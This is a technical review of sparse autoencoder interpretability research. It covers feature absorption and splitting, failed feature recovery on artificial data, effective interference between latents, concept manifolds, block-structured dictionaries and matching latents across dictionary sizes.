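Perpendicular directions need ratios of at least 1. The correlation is the same in both datasets, but only the first contains water without a bird. In the second, water always comes with a bird, just as a comma is always punctuation, and the true pair of directions can't be optimal, whatever the angle between them. Dorrell trained two-latent dictionaries on independent features, on correlated features and on features that were never off together. The dictionaries kept the features separate only where the condition predicted it. None of these tests included a feature that implies the other, as water implies a bird in the second dataset.

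### Splitting and absorption as consequences

In the failing dataset, the objective favors absorption, with one latent for birds without water and another, along u + v, for birds on water. These latents pass the test because they never fire together. Splitting has the same cause, since a "dog" latent with a "labrador" latent inside it is unstable, while separate latents for each breed are stable. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

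The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it covers only small changes to the dictionary, so a quite different dictionary may have a lower loss. In the dataset that passes, replacing the water latent with one along u + v lowers the total loss once λ exceeds about 0.022, if the offset stays at zero. The new latent reconstructs the ten pictures of water alone poorly, but it lowers the loss on the 190 pictures with both.

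A wider dictionary removes even that drawback, as in the coloured-shapes example. Three latents, one each for bird only, water only and both, give a lower loss than the two true directions at any ordinary λ. Dorrell shows that this pattern continues as the dictionary grows. The best unlimited dictionary has one latent for each ray (a straight line from the offset through an activation) and ignores activations within a distance λ of the offset. Since every new ratio of bird to water defines a new ray, more latents lead to more mixtures. The two directions are therefore easier to recover with two latents than with three.

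The theory also covers which features a dictionary can leave in its residual, which matters for methods that search the residual for more concepts. A missing feature can stay there if it varies widely while each existing latent is off. But if a feature occurs only with "dog", the "dog" latent has to include some of that feature's direction, even if the feature is perpendicular to "dog". This is a form of hedging, and it removes part of the feature from the residual before a later pass can search for it.

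Dorrell checked a public SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Among the roughly 3,700 latents that fired often enough, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition on the SAE's training data. But a pair can pass because the child fires without the parent on a single token, and a dictionary full of absorbed features also passes. Passing therefore shows that a dictionary suits its data, but doesn't show that its latents match the network's features.

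A hierarchy inferred from which latents fire together can be specific to the dataset and fail on unfamiliar text. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French or German text, it fires so widely that latents for ordinary grammar fire only where it does, so it looks like their parent. In English, however, one of these supposed children fired 2,129 times, and 2,115 of those were without the foreign-word latent.

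### Recoverable in principle, not recovered in practice

An optimal dictionary is useful only if training finds it. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) used artificial data to test whether it does, with a design from a research agenda called MAIS. The plan was to map when an SAE recovers the true features and when it merges them, as three settings change: the share of features in parent-child pairs, the sparsity penalty and the dictionary size.

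The data contain 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature is active in one input in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2. The features form 128 pairs. In a nested pair, the child can be active only when its parent is, and then only one time in 32. Full recovery means every feature has its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. A merge is a latent that is very close to a combination of two features but not close to either one.

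Plascencia trained 20 SAEs at each of ten settings. None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the features, and none contained a merge. Only 0.42% of the features had a latent of their own that met the threshold. The median cosine between a feature and its best latent was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting. With 256 random directions in place of the latents, it would be about 0.34. Reconstruction was still almost perfect because the SAEs used 12 to 28 times as many active latents as the data required. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

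More training did not help. At the setting with the best alignment, doubling the number of updates moved the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then trained SAEs at all 165 planned settings with a faster standard optimiser, and none of those 3,300 SAEs recovered or merged the features either. A third of them had only 128 latents, so they couldn't have recovered all 256 features. Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%.

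Nesting had little effect, but the design can't separate its effect from that of rarity, because making a feature a child also makes it 32 times rarer. SAEs failed even without nested pairs, so correlation was not the main obstacle here. The merge criterion also covers only pairs, so a latent that mixes five features doesn't count as a merge.

Plascencia distinguishes these results from two theoretical claims. One is that sparse coding can in principle recover features that share dimensions. The other is that, with one parent and one child, the best possible dictionary merges them. The trained SAEs neither recovered such features nor merged them. This doesn't refute either claim, because the SAEs had many features, limited data and an encoder that computes all activations in one step. Any of these, or the path that training takes, could explain the difference.

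The encoder is a plausible cause. Shi and colleagues point out that what can be read from a layer depends on the decoder. For a single linear map to read every combination of active features, the layer needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in the number of features. If the decoder instead searches for the sparsest explanation of each input, a number of dimensions roughly proportional to the number of features can be enough. An SAE's encoder is only a linear map followed by a ReLU, so it doesn't perform this search.

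The data were also difficult, because about eight features are active at once and their directions overlap. One of Dorrell's guarantees for perpendicular features of equal strength requires that every feature appear alone at least once and that the frequencies of all the others add up to no more than 1. Here they add up to almost 8 without nesting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs did separate correlated features in the five-feature test, but that test used perpendicular directions and averaged two active features per input. Plascencia tested only one SAE design on one set of true directions, so nested or sequential designs might do better.

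### Interference that directions don't show

Even when an SAE's directions are known, their angles show only part of how two latents interact. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between latents i and j as

I = (dᵢ·dⱼ) × (share of inputs on which both fire) × (average of zᵢzⱼ on those inputs)

Gull and tern directions with a cosine of 0.8 have no effective interference if the two birds never appear in the same picture. Bird and water directions with a cosine of only 0.1 have an effective interference of 0.1 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.08 if both fire on 20% of pictures and the product of their activations averages 4 on those pictures.

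They trained four types of SAE on activations from Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and about 40 active at a time. In a restricted version, each latent's encoder weights equal its dictionary direction and the encoder has no offset. During training, the overlap among all directions increased while effective interference fell from its peak. Training therefore pushed apart mainly the latents that fire together.

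When each encoder must use its dictionary direction as its weights, overlap between directions causes errors. If i and j both fire, encoder i outputs zᵢ plus an error of (dᵢ·dⱼ)·zⱼ. The simplest way to remove this error is to make the directions perpendicular, though an offset can instead subtract the average error. An encoder with its own weights can avoid responding to dⱼ even when the dictionary directions overlap. When Costa and Tolooshams let encoder weights differ from the dictionary, the directions of many pairs of latents that often fired together moved toward positive overlap. With fully separate encoders, interactions between latents accounted for 40 to 50% of the reconstruction's squared length, counting positive and negative interactions together.

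The angle between a bird latent and a water latent therefore depends partly on the design of the SAE. A restricted SAE may make the latents perpendicular even if the network represents the two concepts in similar directions, so a cosine near zero is weak evidence that the network represents them in distinct directions.

Effective interference can't reveal absorption either, as Costa and Tolooshams acknowledge. In the punctuation example, it is zero both for the true directions, because they are perpendicular, and for the absorbed directions, because they never fire together despite having a cosine of 0.71.

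### Concepts that are not single directions

Representing each concept as one direction, as this report has done so far, may be too simple. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from Llama 3.1 8B for concepts with many related values, such as days, years, temperatures and colours. The activations lay on smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds. When they moved an activation along the curve from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output changed smoothly.

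An SAE can capture such a curve with a small, fixed group of latents that spans the space around it, or tile the curve with latents that each cover one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues describe an intermediate case they call dilution, in which many partly redundant latents cover the curve and no small group is enough to capture it.

Tiling looks like feature splitting. Suppose hue lies on a circle around the offset, and each colour activates only the nearest of several evenly spaced latents. The worst squared error is 19% of the activation's squared length with seven latents and 1.3% with 28, so a larger dictionary keeps dividing the circle. The 28 latents all represent values of one concept, hue. Neighbouring latents have a cosine of 0.97 and opposite ones −1, so cosines can't show that they represent the same concept.

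Dorrell shows that, for small λ, an optimal dictionary splits even a one-dimensional variable into two latents that point in opposite directions if the variable takes its lowest value less than half the time. Otherwise, the dictionary gives the variable a single latent.

Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in Llama, where reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than the manifold has dimensions, on average across five SAE designs. Among the latents for calendar years, some followed the last digit and fired every ten years, while others followed the decade.

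This matters for removing a concept. Suppose a network represents backgrounds along a curve from open sea through shoreline to dry land. A latent that looks like a clean water detector might cover only the open sea, so ablating it would leave the shoreline representation in place. You also can't tell from the number of water latents in a dictionary whether any of them represents water without also representing birds.

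Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model to find latents that belong to the same manifold. The model gives each pair of latents a coupling, which measures how strongly one predicts the other given all the others. Positive couplings suggest capture, and negative couplings suggest tiling. For three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature), the couplings grouped the latents much better than the cosines between their directions did.

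They hoped this would also distinguish latents of one manifold from concepts that merely occur together. The model removes indirect correlations and the effect of latents that fire everywhere, but bird and water are directly correlated. If they are the only two latents, their coupling in the passing dataset is ¼·ln(0.19 × 0.79 / 0.01²) ≈ 1.8. This is strongly positive, so the method would group them as if they spanned one concept.

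### Blocks instead of directions

Another response is to learn groups of directions from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the dictionary into blocks of a few directions each and limits the number of active blocks. Activations within an active block can take any value, including negative ones, so one block can represent a whole curve.

On artificial sums of known manifolds, the three versions of this method reconstructed each manifold from a single block with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. An ordinary SAE reached about 0.53 because it spread each manifold over several latents. In the image model InceptionV1, neurons that researchers had described as separate detectors for curves of different orientation read from one continuous manifold.

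Blocks solve the problem of tiling but may worsen the mixing of correlated concepts. In the passing dataset, separate blocks for bird and water give an average of 0.40 active blocks per picture. A single block large enough for both gives 0.21 and reconstructs every picture equally well, so a penalty on active blocks favours the shared block. Rotating the directions inside that block changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so the block would identify the plane that contains bird and water but not the two directions within it.

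### Whether two levels describe the same feature

Comparing levels requires some way to match their latents. A shared direction isn't enough, because a latent with the same direction can fire on different tokens in different layers. When Dorrell applied his layer-8 SAE to layer 6 on the same text, one latent that had fired on 6 to 38% of the tokens near the start of a passage fired on all of them.

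One-to-one matching between dictionaries of different sizes fails whenever one broad latent corresponds to several narrow ones. Optimal transport, a general technique for comparing distributions, can match one latent to several. It assigns each latent some mass and each pair of latents a distance, such as 1 minus their cosine similarity. It then finds the way to move all the mass from one dictionary to the other that minimizes the total distance moved, weighted by mass.

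If the costs depend only on directions, however, such a match can't distinguish a general concept from a mixture. Suppose a small dictionary has a latent along (u + v)/√2, and a larger one has separate latents for bird (u) and water (v). Each has a cosine of 0.71 with the broad latent, so half the mass goes to each at a cost of 0.29. Now suppose the broad latent is "bird" and the narrow ones are gull and tern, each an equal sum of the bird direction and a species direction. The cosines, the split of mass and the cost are the same.

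Firing patterns distinguish these two cases. When the broad latent fires strongly, bird and water usually fire together, while gull and tern rarely do. But if the larger dictionary had a separate latent for "bird on water", the bird, water and "bird on water" latents would also rarely fire together, and the broad latent would look like a general concept with subtypes.

Comparing the broad latent with the narrow water latent therefore requires intervening on the network while it processes inputs that break the correlation between birds and water. Suppose we remove the broad latent from the network's activations on pictures of birds against plain grey, then restore it and remove the water latent. If only the first removal makes the network misclassify the birds, the broad latent contained part of the bird representation, and the two latents do not describe the same feature.
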